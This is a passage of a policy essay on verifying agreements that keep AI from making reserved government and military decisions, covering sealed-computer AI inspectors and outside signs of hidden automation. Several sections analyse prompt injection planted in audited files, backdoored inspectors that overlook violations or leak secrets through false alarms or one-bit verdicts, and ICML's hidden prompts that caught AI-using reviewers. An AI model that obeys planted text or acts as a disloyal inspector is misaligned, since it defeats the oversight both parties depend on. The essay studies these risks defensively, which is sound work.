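A manager who wants her staff to follow an AI's ranking will probably tell them in an email or a meeting rather than in the decision log, and the ranking program may leave traces in network logs and invoices. This material can reveal delegation that is missing from official records. But if an agency's 200 employees each write 60 messages a day for 250 working days, they produce 3 million a year. A person spending 30 seconds on each would need 25,000 hours, or about 14 working years. Few governments would let a foreign official read even one day's worth of these messages.

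An AI inspector, a system that examines a party's confidential records and reports only an agreed verdict, could do the reading instead. At 100 tokens a message, the 3 million messages come to 300 million tokens, which a handful of chips could process in a few days. The rival would receive an answer such as "no violation found" without seeing any of the messages.

### A reader that can forget

Human inspectors notice more than their task requires and remember it afterwards, and nobody can fully examine them in advance. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace*, argues that software avoids this problem because both sides can examine a program in full beforehand and confirm that it will keep and send only the agreed result.

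An AI inspector consists of a model that judges the files and a conventional program that loads them, releases the verdict and deletes everything else. Engineers from both sides can check the program, but nobody can read the model's billions of numbers like ordinary code. The engineers can therefore be fairly sure what the inspector will delete, but less sure how it will judge the files.

The Verifier's questions can also reveal its own secrets. If it asks whether a ministry runs a ranking program on a particular server, the ministry learns that the Verifier knows about the server and may work out who told the Verifier. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the same problem in tests of AI models, where the developer wants to hide its model and the evaluator wants to hide its test questions.

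The parties could agree on general questions about delegation and let the Verifier submit its specific leads encrypted, so that only the inspector can read them. A dishonest Verifier might then use a "lead" to search for unrelated military secrets. *Auditor in a box*, a 2026 prototype of an AI inspector, includes a possible safeguard in one of its example plans. The plan's first step compares each hidden instruction with a published policy and stops the process if the instruction goes beyond that policy.

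### An inspection from start to finish

In the simplest version of the proposal, both parties commission the inspector together, agree on its questions, give it access to one side's files and receive the same report. Suppose two countries agree that officials must decide every application to export advanced machine tools. One of them declares that 12 officials decide about 900 applications a month and that no AI system ranks or recommends anything in their office. An inspection of its work in March might go like this:

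1. Both countries sign three questions. Did any AI output reach an official before a decision? Did managers press officials to follow it? Did an official examine the file in every case?
2. The ministry has sent its rival hash codes of its emails, meeting notes, case files, network logs and invoices every evening in March. It now loads the files themselves into a sealed computer, which checks them against the codes.
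3. The inspector works out what it would expect to find if the declaration were true and if it were false, then looks for evidence that separates the two. It finds an email in which a manager tells an official to "check the Thursday sheet first".
4. No such sheet is in the archive, so the inspector asks for it. The ministry replies that it was a list of phone numbers and that nobody kept it. But the network log shows a file arriving every Thursday at 07:00 from an undeclared server. The inspector asks for the server's records and finds a program that ranks applications. Officials followed its ranking in 871 of 900 cases.
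5. The inspector sends both countries the report below, and the computer deletes the files.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Did AI output reach officials before they decided? | Yes |
| Did managers press officials to follow it? | Yes |
| Did an official examine every file? | Cannot tell |
| Requests for further files that the ministry met | 16 of 17 |
| Signs of altered files | None found |

The rival does not learn who applied, what they wanted to sell or what the ministry knows about their customers. The two lines about access and alteration matter because an inspector that has seen only a third of the archive can truthfully report that it found nothing.

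The parties could limit the report to a single bit, "violation" or "no violation", which would reveal even less. But a ministry that withheld half its files could then receive the same "no violation" result as one that opened all of them. A second bit, for whether the inspector had enough access to judge, would fix this while revealing little more.

Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that a mutually trusted AI system could check complex claims about secret material, such as a rival's AI model, and reveal only the answer. They thought this would depend on favourable developments in AI. Models have since become much more capable, so the main obstacle now is probably getting both sides to trust the system.

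### The sealed computer and the neutral data centre

The inspector needs a computer that neither side can spy on or secretly reprogram. Confidential computing offers a commercial version, called an enclave, which *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates for the keys derived from them. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key that encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops, so any data left in memory is unreadable.

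The chip's attestation contains a hash of the software, but this is useful only if outsiders can rebuild that software from public code and get the same hash. Before releasing any files, each party sends the chip a fresh random number to include in the attestation, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. If the enclave works as designed, spying on it would require the computer's operator and the chip's manufacturer to collude.

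That may reassure two companies that rent a computer from a third, but it would reassure China much less, because American companies design the main chips of this kind and the US government could pressure them. Harack considers confidential computing good enough for most commercial work, but warns against relying on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips are secure enough against such states.

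Harack's alternative is a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The Prover does its ordinary work at home on equipment that produces hash commitments. It later brings the data to the centre, where the commitments show whether the data is the original. Guards from both countries could search everyone who enters, and engineers could destroy the drives after each inspection.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar auditing site that would not need a chip both sides trust. The site would rely on physical monitoring and on repeating each computation and comparing the results. Each side could supply one machine. If the two machines ran the same inspector on the same files and produced different verdicts, engineers would know something was wrong. Neutral centres for this purpose are still only proposals, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually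 trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

Encryption without special hardware would avoid many of these problems, but it is far too slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites times of hundreds of seconds per token for running language models this way. At 200 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take about 28 hours.

### What exists so far

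The first practical trial took place in 2024, when OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how both sides approved the code and an enclave ran it, releasing only the result. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

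Harack writes that this approach could be used at scale today. But the trial used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial therefore missed its central goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

A second trial, announced in August 2026, reached that goal. The AI evaluation institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model and Google could not see the questions.

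Trask, Messing and colleagues disclose in their technical report that nobody outside Google could check all the code, because rewriting Gemini's software to use only open components would have been too much work. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's attestation. AVERI knew about the unchecked code and accepted the arrangement, but a rival state probably would not accept it.

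Both trials tested a model, whereas in an inspection of human decisions the inspected party supplies the archive and may have good reason to falsify it. The trials do show that cautious organisations will let their secrets be processed together inside a sealed computer. NIST is now also working with OpenMined on secure ways to evaluate AI.

*Auditor in a box* describes a prototype that is closer to what a delegation agreement needs. The prototype runs an openly available model in an enclave, and both parties sign a plan that fixes the inputs, every step and the permitted output. It works on example plans, but its developers say it is not yet ready for regular use.

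Duddu and He studied what such a model might reveal. An enclave hides the computation, but the model can still repeat a secret in its answer if asked a cleverly worded question. They trained models to resist such questions, and had a second model check each answer and rewrite it if it revealed too much. They report negligible leakage, but their tests used public texts and small models, and the protected details were mostly names and similar items marked in advance. In an export office, the secret might be a pattern across a hundred files that nobody had thought to mark.

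*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design for an agency that uses AI to help score research proposals. For each proposal, an enclave would sign a bundle containing the score and hashes of the original file, the text the model read, the model and the scoring rules. An appeals board could then confirm that the agency had used the declared model on the proposal the applicant sent. Bicakci stresses that the bundle would not show that the score was fair. An AI inspector could produce the same kind of bundle, which would let both countries confirm which model had read which files, but not that it had judged them well.

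### What mathematics can and cannot replace

The parties would not need a trusted computer if the Prover could give a zero-knowledge proof that the inspector's finding was correct. These proofs suit simple facts like signatures and times, but judging whether an official had enough information to decide may require the opinion of an expert, an outside source of answers that computer scientists call an oracle.

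*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, October 2026) proved that no zero-knowledge method works for every computation that consults an oracle. The proof uses the random oracle model, a standard setting in which the oracle's answers are random but never change. The result holds even if the Verifier has much more time than the computation takes. It also holds if the Verifier may learn part of the secret, as long as it cannot recover the whole secret or find another that would pass the same check.

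The proof uses a table that the oracle fills with random zeros and ones. With 20 columns, it has 2<sup>20</sup> rows, or about a million. The Prover claims that one row contains only zeros, and the secret is which row. Anyone who knows the row can check it by asking the oracle 20 questions, but finding it without help could take a million questions or more.

About 37% of such tables have no all-zero row, and for these the claim is false. A cheating Prover could then pick any row, pretend it contains only zeros, and otherwise behave exactly like an honest Prover. The Verifier would accept the claim unless it asked the oracle about that row, and to do that it has to know which row it is. Any method that reliably catches this kind of cheating therefore also reveals an honest Prover's secret.

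The same problem could arise with confidential files. A rival needs the file if its only way to check an expert's opinion is to ask her about the file again. Chiesa and colleagues show that debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, has the same problem. A dishonest system can reveal the secret if both systems know it, and the original proof applies if only one does.

The theorem rules out a universal method, but many particular questions may still have private proofs. Chiesa and colleagues also found a general way around it, in which the oracle signs its answers. The expert would sign her opinion of each file. The ministry could then prove in zero knowledge that it holds valid signed opinions supporting its claim, without showing the files or the opinions. The signer could also be trusted hardware, such as an enclave running an AI inspector. But the signer sees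 the secrets and could sign a false answer, so both sides still have to trust it.

### How reliably models find violations

Published tests cover parts of the inspector's job, such as finding particular passages in long texts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that the model scored 77.3% on a test of picking the right passage from eight similar ones in texts of up to about 128,000 tokens, but only 26.6% at a million tokens. The best competitor scored 94.8% at the shorter length. Newer models probably do better, but the test measures retrieval rather than judgement.

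A million tokens covers only about 10,000 of the agency's 3 million messages. An inspector would have to read the archive in more than 2,300 pieces of 128,000 tokens each, keeping notes as it went. It might then overlook the connection between an email in one piece and a network log in another.

An AI inspector would also raise many false alarms in a large archive. The best model in the experiment by Dai and colleagues had a false alarm rate of 5%, which would mean 150,000 innocent messages flagged in an archive of 3 million. Even a rate of one in a thousand would produce 3,000. A verdict should therefore rest on several kinds of evidence that agree, as the email, the network log and the ranking program do in the export example.

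*Auditor in a box* lets the accused party appeal by submitting more evidence to the same enclave. A public log records every attempt, so others can see if a party keeps adjusting its evidence until it passes. The developers reason that evidence to disprove a false accusation must exist somewhere. That is too optimistic for human review, because an official who read a file on paper and thought about it away from the office may have no record of doing so.

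### Doctored files and planted instructions

An AI inspector can read only the files the Prover gives it. A ministry could leave out an incriminating folder, or use AI to write thousands of harmless emails to replace it. The evening hash codes make faking the emails harder, because the ministry would have to invent each day's messages that same day. Detecting missing files, like detecting missing decisions, requires comparison with records that someone else keeps.

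A reader commenting on *Auditor in a box* suggests connecting the inspector directly to the data centre, so that it could run its own searches instead of accepting a prepared archive. That would make it harder to doctor the files, but the Prover could still build a fake system for the inspector to search. The developers recommend that human auditors return periodically to check that the inspector is still connected to the systems the organisation really uses.

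Someone could also plant text in the files to mislead the inspector, since language models sometimes follow instructions they find in a document. Bicakci's design reduces each document to its visible text before the model reads it, and records anything suspicious it removes. This filtering can miss new tricks. An AI could look for them more flexibly, but then the parties would have to verify that AI too.

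*Auditor in a box* uses a public model, which lets both sides examine the inspector but also lets a cheating Prover practise on a copy until it finds a set of files that passes. The parties could make this harder by approving ten models in advance and drawing one at random after the Prover has committed to its files, so that a cheating Prover would need files that fool most of the ten.

### Hidden loyalties and shared blind spots

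A country that supplies the inspector might train it to overlook that country's own violations. Examining the model's weights would not reliably reveal this, and the model might behave correctly in every test that lacks the right trigger. According to the same comment on *Auditor in a box*, a disloyal model could also spy by raising a false alarm whenever it found a particular secret. Even if the accused party won its appeal, the rival would already know that the files contained the secret.

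The comment proposes using five models from five countries and releasing only the majority's verdict, so that at least three would have to collude to falsify it. A panel would also make fewer accidental errors. If each model misses a violation 10% of the time and the misses are independent, a majority misses it only about 0.9% of the time. But if all five are derived from the same model and fail on the same files, the rate stays close to 10%.

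Even models from rival countries may share weaknesses, because developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's outputs. If the ministry's secret ranking program is related to the inspector, the inspector might also mistake the program's reasoning for a careful official's because it resembles the inspector's own.

### What the verdicts give away

A series of one-bit verdicts can reveal a lot, even though each one reveals very little. Suppose a rival wants to know how long an air force takes on average to approve a strike, and the answer is between 0 and 64 minutes. The rival asks whether the average is over 32 minutes, then halves the remaining range with each question. Six answers give the time to within a minute. If a disloyal inspector could choose one bit to send each week, it could spell out an eleven-letter word in a year.

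The parties can limit this by fixing all the questions before the inspector answers any, and by setting a maximum number per year. They also have to hide what the inspector does while it produces an answer. Duddu and He note that longer answers take longer to generate, so an observer who times the answers can learn something about them. Their system pads every answer to the same length. When it searches a database, it reads every record in a fixed order, so that nobody can tell which ones were relevant.

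Adding random noise can protect some numerical results. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a system that combines British and American cancer statistics in an enclave. The system adds noise to the totals and hides any result below five. Noise is suitable for patient counts, but adding it to a yes-or-no verdict would sometimes lead to an honest party being falsely accused.

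### Who checks the checker

Each side could test the inspector on mock archives before accepting it. Its engineers would write some archives that contain a hidden violation and others that look suspicious but are innocent, and keep them secret from the other side. If the inspector finds the violation in all 299 archives that contain one, the testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations of that kind. The test is weak evidence that the inspector would catch tricks the engineers didn't think of, and the parties would have to repeat it whenever they changed the model.

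Someone also has to keep the list of approved models and programs against which each attestation is checked. Bicakci warns that the inspected agency would have a conflict of interest if it kept the list, and prefers an independent body. For important decisions he also suggests using enclaves from more than one manufacturer.

AI could help with all of this, for example by searching the inspector's code for flaws. But if a second AI approves the inspector, the parties need a reason to trust that second AI. At some point people from both sides have to examine something themselves, such as the program that controls the output, the results of the mock inspections or the locks on the building.

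### Whether the inspector is itself a delegation

An agreement that reserves important decisions for humans would look inconsistent if an AI decided who had broken it. An accusation could end the agreement or lead to sanctions, so it is at least as serious as many of the decisions the agreement covers. The usual reply is that the AI only gathers evidence and humans decide whether there was a breach. The parties could write this into the agreement by including that judgment among the decisions reserved for humans.

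But a commission that receives one bit can only accept or reject the verdict, because it has nothing else to examine. It is in the same position as the credit officer who sees only a score and a button. The secrecy that makes AI inspection acceptable to the host therefore makes the commission's review more likely to be nominal. Bicakci's design avoids this because the human panel reads the research proposal alongside the AI's scores, but a commission of rivals could not read the whole archive in the same way.

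One compromise is for the AI inspector to give a list of the documents behind an accusation to the host alone. The host could then accept the finding, appeal inside the enclave, or open those documents to human inspectors with the irrelevant parts covered. In the export example, the documents might be one email, one network log and one ranking list. If the host refused all three options, the people on the commission, rather than an AI, would have to decide what the refusal meant.

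A finding of no violation is harder to review than a reported violation because it doesn't identify particular documents. People could check a few randomly chosen folders after some of these findings, though each check would reveal some of the host's confidential material. Without such checks, the commission would have to trust the inspector's finding.

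## Detecting hidden automation from outside

An AI inspector can read a party's files only if that party agrees to load them. A rival that refuses every inspection still fires weapons, sets prices, publishes documents and hires staff where others can see. These actions may have a behavioural signature, such as a speed or scale that suggests a machine is making the decisions. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) describe how the economist Armen Alchian used only public share prices in 1954 to work out that lithium was the fuel in the new hydrogen bomb. Hidden automation leaves fewer traces than a large data centre, because it can be detected from outside only when it acts, and only if it acts differently from people.

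### Drones in combat

Speed is the most obvious sign of an autonomous weapon. Altmann expects a remote operator to need seconds for the signal to travel and perhaps minutes to think, while an autonomous weapon could react in a fraction of a second. Suppose a truck leaves a barn and a drone circling overhead fires 0.8 seconds later. If the images take half a second to reach the operator and his command takes half a second to reach the drone, he cannot have ordered the shot in response to the truck. Observers would need accurate times for both events and would have to rule out an earlier order to fire, given for some other reason.

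The number of drones in an attack can also suggest automation. Kallenborn thinks it unlikely that hundreds of drones attacking together each have an operator. But large groups of drones can fly preprogrammed routes, which worries arms controllers much less. He therefore suggests watching whether the drones adapt to events, for instance by changing course when their target moves.

Altmann would count the groups of drones that act independently. Four operators might steer 200 drones flying in four groups. If the swarm splits into 50 groups that each respond to something different, it would need about 50 operators. Too many independent groups, or a reaction too fast for a human, would give the treaty body a reason to ask for the sealed recordings of the attack.

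Drones that crash or miss can provide physical evidence. Russia and Ukraine lose many drones, and investigators can search the wreckage for flight logs, images and video. Kallenborn would treat the lack of any means of receiving remote commands as strong evidence that a drone is autonomous, and the lack of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that it is not. The presence of an AI chip is weak evidence of autonomy, because the chip may only help the drone steer towards a target that a person chose.

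Both of Kallenborn's stronger inferences have exceptions. A drone without a receiver may have flown to coordinates that an officer entered before launch. Kallenborn also notes that building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built paintball guns that aim themselves, so a missing AI chip is stronger evidence against sophisticated target selection than against crude versions. Military drones are also harder to examine than commercial ones because they may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and investigators have no reference copies of their software.

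An accusation based on such evidence can easily end in a standoff. In March 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. Turkey's defence industry chief denied that anyone had used the drone this way, though he acknowledged that Turkish weapons could carry the technology. Kallenborn suggests combining forensics with intercepted orders, military doctrine and training. For example, an army that buys 10,000 drones and trains only 100 pilots probably does not expect a person to fly each one.

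### German petrol stations

Companies rarely announce that software sets their prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, tried to infer the use of such software from the prices. German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority within a minute, so the researchers had a record of 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. They measured how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival.

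For each measure, the researchers tested every week in a long period as a possible dividing line between old and new behaviour, and picked the week that best separated the two. Because a new manager might explain a sudden change in one measure, they classed a station as automated only if at least two measures changed within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test. Most of the changes came in mid-2017, when trade publications reported that AI pricing software had become widely available in Germany.

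The final version of the study dropped the size of price changes as a measure and added reactions to oil prices and local weather. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put the share of automated stations at about 20% in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Because the two estimates use different measures, they differ by about 1,600 of the 16,027 stations.

The researchers had no list of software customers to check individual stations against. One software company even told them that it had never been active in Germany, contrary to its advertising material. But profit margins rose by roughly 15% at stations that adopted the software, and by almost 40% in small markets where every station did, so the measures probably picked up a real change in how stations set prices, even if they misclassified many stations.

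The same approach should work on other dated public decisions, such as building permits or export licences. A Verifier could look for a week in which an agency suddenly began to decide faster and at more regular intervals. But the Verifier can detect this change only with records from before it happened. Assad and colleagues would have missed any station that automated before 2016, and a Verifier would miss a new agency that has used AI since its first day.

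### AI-written text

Researchers have estimated how much published text involves AI by tracking words that language models overuse. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic. They projected how often each word would have appeared without AI and compared this with how often it did. They applied the method to more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of those published in 2024.

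Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the calculation. Let *p* be the share of abstracts that would contain a word without AI, *q* the share that do contain it, and *β* the share of abstracts written with AI help. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, *q* could be no larger than (1 − *β*)*p* + *β*. Rearranging gives

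*β* ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected 33%, so AI helped with at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, of them. Checking for any of a large set of such words gives a higher and more accurate estimate, which reached 89% for full papers in December 2025. In simulations where the researchers knew the true share, the method's estimates were within two percentage points of it.

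The calculation works for a large collection but is almost useless for a single abstract. A third of abstracts would contain "these" even without AI, so finding the word in one is almost no evidence that its author used AI. Across 100,000 abstracts, random variation averages out, and an excess of 17 points is far too large to be chance.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by late 2024, AI had written or substantially changed up to 24% of the text in company press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. The method compares word frequencies in each collection with those in known human and AI text, and finds the mixture of the two that fits best. When the researchers tested it on mixtures they had made themselves, it put the AI share of UN text at 13.1% when the true share was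 10%, and at 2.5% when there was no AI text. An estimate of 3% for a ministry would therefore not show that it had used AI. The method can also underestimate AI use, because it misses AI text that people have edited heavily.

Atkinson and O'Bryan ran a commercial AI-text detector, Pangram, on 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese government sources. In 2021, the share of text flagged as AI-written was near zero for all ten. By 2026, the average share was 7% for the Chinese sources and 5% for the American ones, and four of the ten showed a statistically significant signal. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes many of the country's rules for AI, had one of the highest Chinese shares, at 13%. The US Army journal *Military Review* had 10%, while the White House science office showed no signal.

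The detector flagged the whole of one document from the Cyberspace Administration, but the document was a commentary praising a policy on digital services for foreign visitors, and officials may have settled the policy before anyone used AI to write the commentary. The detector's results therefore don't show that AI writes 13% of China's AI rules. Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend using the scores to choose which sources to examine more closely. They also warn that publishing such scores could lead to false accusations, or contribute to a race if governments take them as proof that a rival is adopting AI faster.

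### A marker that caught individual reviewers

A planted marker can give much stronger evidence about one person than word frequencies can. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used such markers in 2026 to check researchers who were reviewing each other's papers. Some had agreed not to use language models at all. The organisers hid instructions in the papers that would lead an AI to put an unusual phrase in its review but were invisible to a human reader. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on this, reports that the instructions exposed 506 reviewers who had broken the rule, 51 of them in more than half of their reviews. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) states that the conference rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of these reviewers.

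The phrase is strong evidence of AI use because a person would hardly ever write it by accident. But the marker works only if someone gives the whole file to an AI and leaves the phrase in. It also stops working once reviewers know to look for it.

A Verifier could in principle hide a similar marker in an application to a foreign ministry. If the refusal letter contained the phrase, an AI had read the application and helped to write the letter, though a person might still have made the decision. The ministry could reasonably call this an attack on its computers, so an agreement would need to permit it explicitly.

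### Computer help in chess

A chess player who secretly follows a computer has delegated every move while remaining formally in charge. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) looks for such players using a statistical method by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. Regan (2025) explains the method in *Arbiters Corner April 2025*.

A quick screening test for cheating in chess counts how often a player chose the computer's preferred move and compares this with the usual rate for players of the same strength. It puts the result on a scale where 50 is normal and the standard deviation is 5. An honest player should reach 65 about once in 750 tries and 70 about once in 30,000. But FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 such scores a year, so about three honest results a year should reach 70 by chance. A Verifier who watches thousands of strikes or permits will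 also see improbable events by chance.

Regan never treats the screening score as proof of cheating. A slower test examines each position the player faced, and most often it shows that the best moves were unusually obvious. In his view, a result 2.5 standard deviations above expectation can support other evidence of cheating, but a judgement based on statistics alone requires about 5 standard deviations.

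A high threshold protects honest players but misses careful cheats. Oxera's *Computer move?*, an analysis by an economics consultancy, points out that a top player may need help with only one or two moves in a game, which hardly changes the average. A commander who consults an AI only for the most important decision would be just as hard to detect. The method can also flag honest players. Oxera cites work by Barnes and Hernandez-Castro, who found that it would flag at least 92 players in 120,000 games from before 2005, when cheating by computer was nearly impossible.

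Chess is also an unusually favourable case for detection. A player often has dozens of legal moves, and computers find better ones than any human, so frequent agreement with a computer is suspicious. A caseworker usually either grants a claim or refuses it, and a careful one will nearly always agree with a good AI, even without using it. Shared mistakes would be stronger evidence of hidden automation than shared correct decisions. If a model counts one kind of payslip twice, and an office keeps refusing the tenants who submit that kind, the office is probably following the model. An outsider would need many complaints from tenants and a copy of the model to notice this.

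### Indirect signs

Organisations also leave traces in their budgets, recruitment and working hours. Each of the signs below has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where an outsider might find it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff numbers fall but output does not | Budgets and published totals | Contractors do the work, or the cases have become simpler |
| Decisions at all hours | Times on emails and public notices | Night shifts, or a server that sends the day's letters overnight |
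| Advertisements for software engineers replace those for caseworkers | Recruitment sites | The engineers are building tools for the remaining caseworkers |
| Large purchases of AI services | Procurement records | Staff use AI for translation or drafting |
| Different offices react identically at the same moment | Prices, permits and other public decisions | Headquarters sent them all the same instruction |

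Atkinson and O'Bryan describe procurement and staffing records as noisy and hard to compare between countries. Governments also leave out the most sensitive uses. US agencies must publish lists of their AI systems, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Some Chinese military procurement notices have asked for tools built on DeepSeek's models. These notices show that the military wants the tools, but not which decisions it will delegate to them.

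Identical reactions are the most interesting sign because they can connect organisations that claim to decide separately. If 30 lenders start refusing bakeries on the same Tuesday, with no news to explain it, they may be using the same model. Clark and Ershov suggest that competing petrol stations could similarly end up coordinating their prices if they buy the same software. Outsiders usually cannot see which software each firm bought, so Clark and Ershov call for competition authorities to survey it.

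### What a flag is worth

Even a good test raises many false alarms when few of the parties tested are cheating. Suppose 50 of 1,000 firms secretly let AI make covered decisions, and a test based on outside signs catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest firms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Honest | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |
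| Total | about 93 | about 907 | 1,000 |

Slightly more than half of the flagged firms are honest, so a flag can justify an inspection but not a finding that a firm broke the agreement. Inspectors who visit only the 93 flagged firms will reach 90% of the cheats with less than a tenth of the work of visiting every firm.

The share of flagged firms that are actually cheating depends heavily on how common cheating is. If only five firms cheat, the same test flags four or five of them and about 50 honest ones. Regan makes this point about chess. He estimates that roughly one player in 10,000 cheats in person but about one in 50 does online, so a player with the same score is much more likely to be cheating if the game was online.

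A second test can help a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the Verifier applies a second test with the same error rates to the flagged firms. About 41 cheats and two honest firms would fail both tests, so a firm that failed both would be guilty about 94% of the time. In practice, the errors are seldom unrelated. A bank with offices in three time zones, for example, will make decisions at all hours and also respond unusually fast, so it could fail tests for both signs even if it is honest.

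A government judging a rival state has no population of 1,000 from which to learn how common cheating is, so it has to start from its own suspicion. A government that puts the chance of cheating at 5% before this test will raise it to about 49% after a flag, while one that starts at 50% will end at about 95%. Two allies could therefore see the same evidence and disagree about whether the rival had cheated. If the agreement allows challenge inspections, a flag would be a better reason to request one than to impose penalties.

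### Slowing down, and rules that people set

A cheat who knows which signs others are looking for can remove many of them. A program can wait a random time between four and 20 minutes before each decision, stop at weekends and occasionally overrule itself. Writers can delete the words that models overuse, and Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that some already do this.

These disguises hurt some violators much more than others. A benefits agency loses almost nothing by sending a refusal 20 minutes later, while an air-defence or drone unit that waits as long as a human would gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. Reaction time is therefore a more reliable sign of automation in fast combat than in office work. But an armed force could keep its weapons under human control in peacetime and switch to autonomy when war begins, leaving observers nothing to detect until it was too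 late to respond.

Speed also shows only that a machine carried out the action, not who set the policy it followed. A petrol station's owner can choose a goal for the pricing software, such as keeping market share, and set a minimum price. One supplier cited by Assad and colleagues reported that 80–90% of owners left the default operation alone. An owner who thought carefully about the settings and one who never opened the menu could produce equally fast price changes. If an agreement lets software apply a rule that people approved in advance, outsiders cannot tell from speed alone whether anyone broke the agreement.

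Lawful use of AI will gradually weaken many of the other signs. Suppose the agreement allows officials to use AI for drafting and analysis, and the test in the earlier example now flags 80% of honest firms as well as 90% of cheats. It would flag 45 cheats and 760 honest firms, so only about 6% of the flagged firms would be cheating, barely more than the 5% among all firms. This has already happened in biomedical writing, where signs of AI help in a paper no longer distinguish its authors from most of their colleagues.

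The comparison with earlier human behaviour will become less reliable too. Holzwarth and colleagues project word use forward from 2018–2022, and acknowledge that the projection becomes more doubtful each year as people pick up the style of the models they read. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) relies on British and Swedish documents from 2014 to 2020 to be sure that people wrote them. Parties that want to compare a rival's future conduct with its past would need to record response times, working hours and output before its offices automate, because they cannot measure the human baseline afterwards.

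## Insiders and whistleblowers when fewer humans remain

Only an office's staff know how it makes decisions, though outsiders can see how fast it makes them. A caseworker knows whether she opens the files or just clicks "accept", and an engineer knows which program's outputs go to which desk. A spoken instruction to follow the AI leaves no physical trace, so testimony from the people who gave or received it can be the only direct evidence that anyone broke a delegation limit.

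### What defectors revealed, and how late

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a few insiders can reveal and how long that can take. The treaty banning such weapons took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, and had no inspectors. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that workers there raised concerns about spores in the air, clogged filters and neglected maintenance. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years after it happened.

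Western governments suspected a violation but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the programme, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the ban took effect. Kanadjan Alibekov, a former senior deputy director of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that did much of the work, followed him to the West in 1992. By then the United States and Britain were certain enough to challenge Russia openly, and they were still doing so in 1993, according to *Nuclear blindness*, a 1999 overview. It also lists what remained unknown, including what had happened at Defence Ministry sites that Western experts had been unable to visit.

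UN inspectors had been searching Iraq for banned weapons for four years when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq had just admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. After Kamel left, it admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with them, and led the inspectors to boxes of documents at a chicken farm. Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had since destroyed its weapons, but that part of his account received little attention before the 2003 invasion.

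American officials gave much more weight to another Iraqi, code-named Curveball, who told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories. He later admitted he had made them up. Governments believed the part of each story that fitted their suspicions, so an agreement needs a way to check insiders' claims as well as hear them.

### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose *N* people know about a violation, and each reports it in a given year with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

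1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If each insider independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is about 99% for 1,000 insiders, 39% for 100 and 5% for 10. An agency that secretly replaces 90 of its 100 caseworkers with AI therefore removes most of the witnesses by committing the violation. A secret missile programme, by contrast, has to hire more people as it grows.

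Nobody has measured *p* for delegation. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated a similar rate from three American scandals that insiders exposed:

- the mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed, with up to 30,000 people involved for six years
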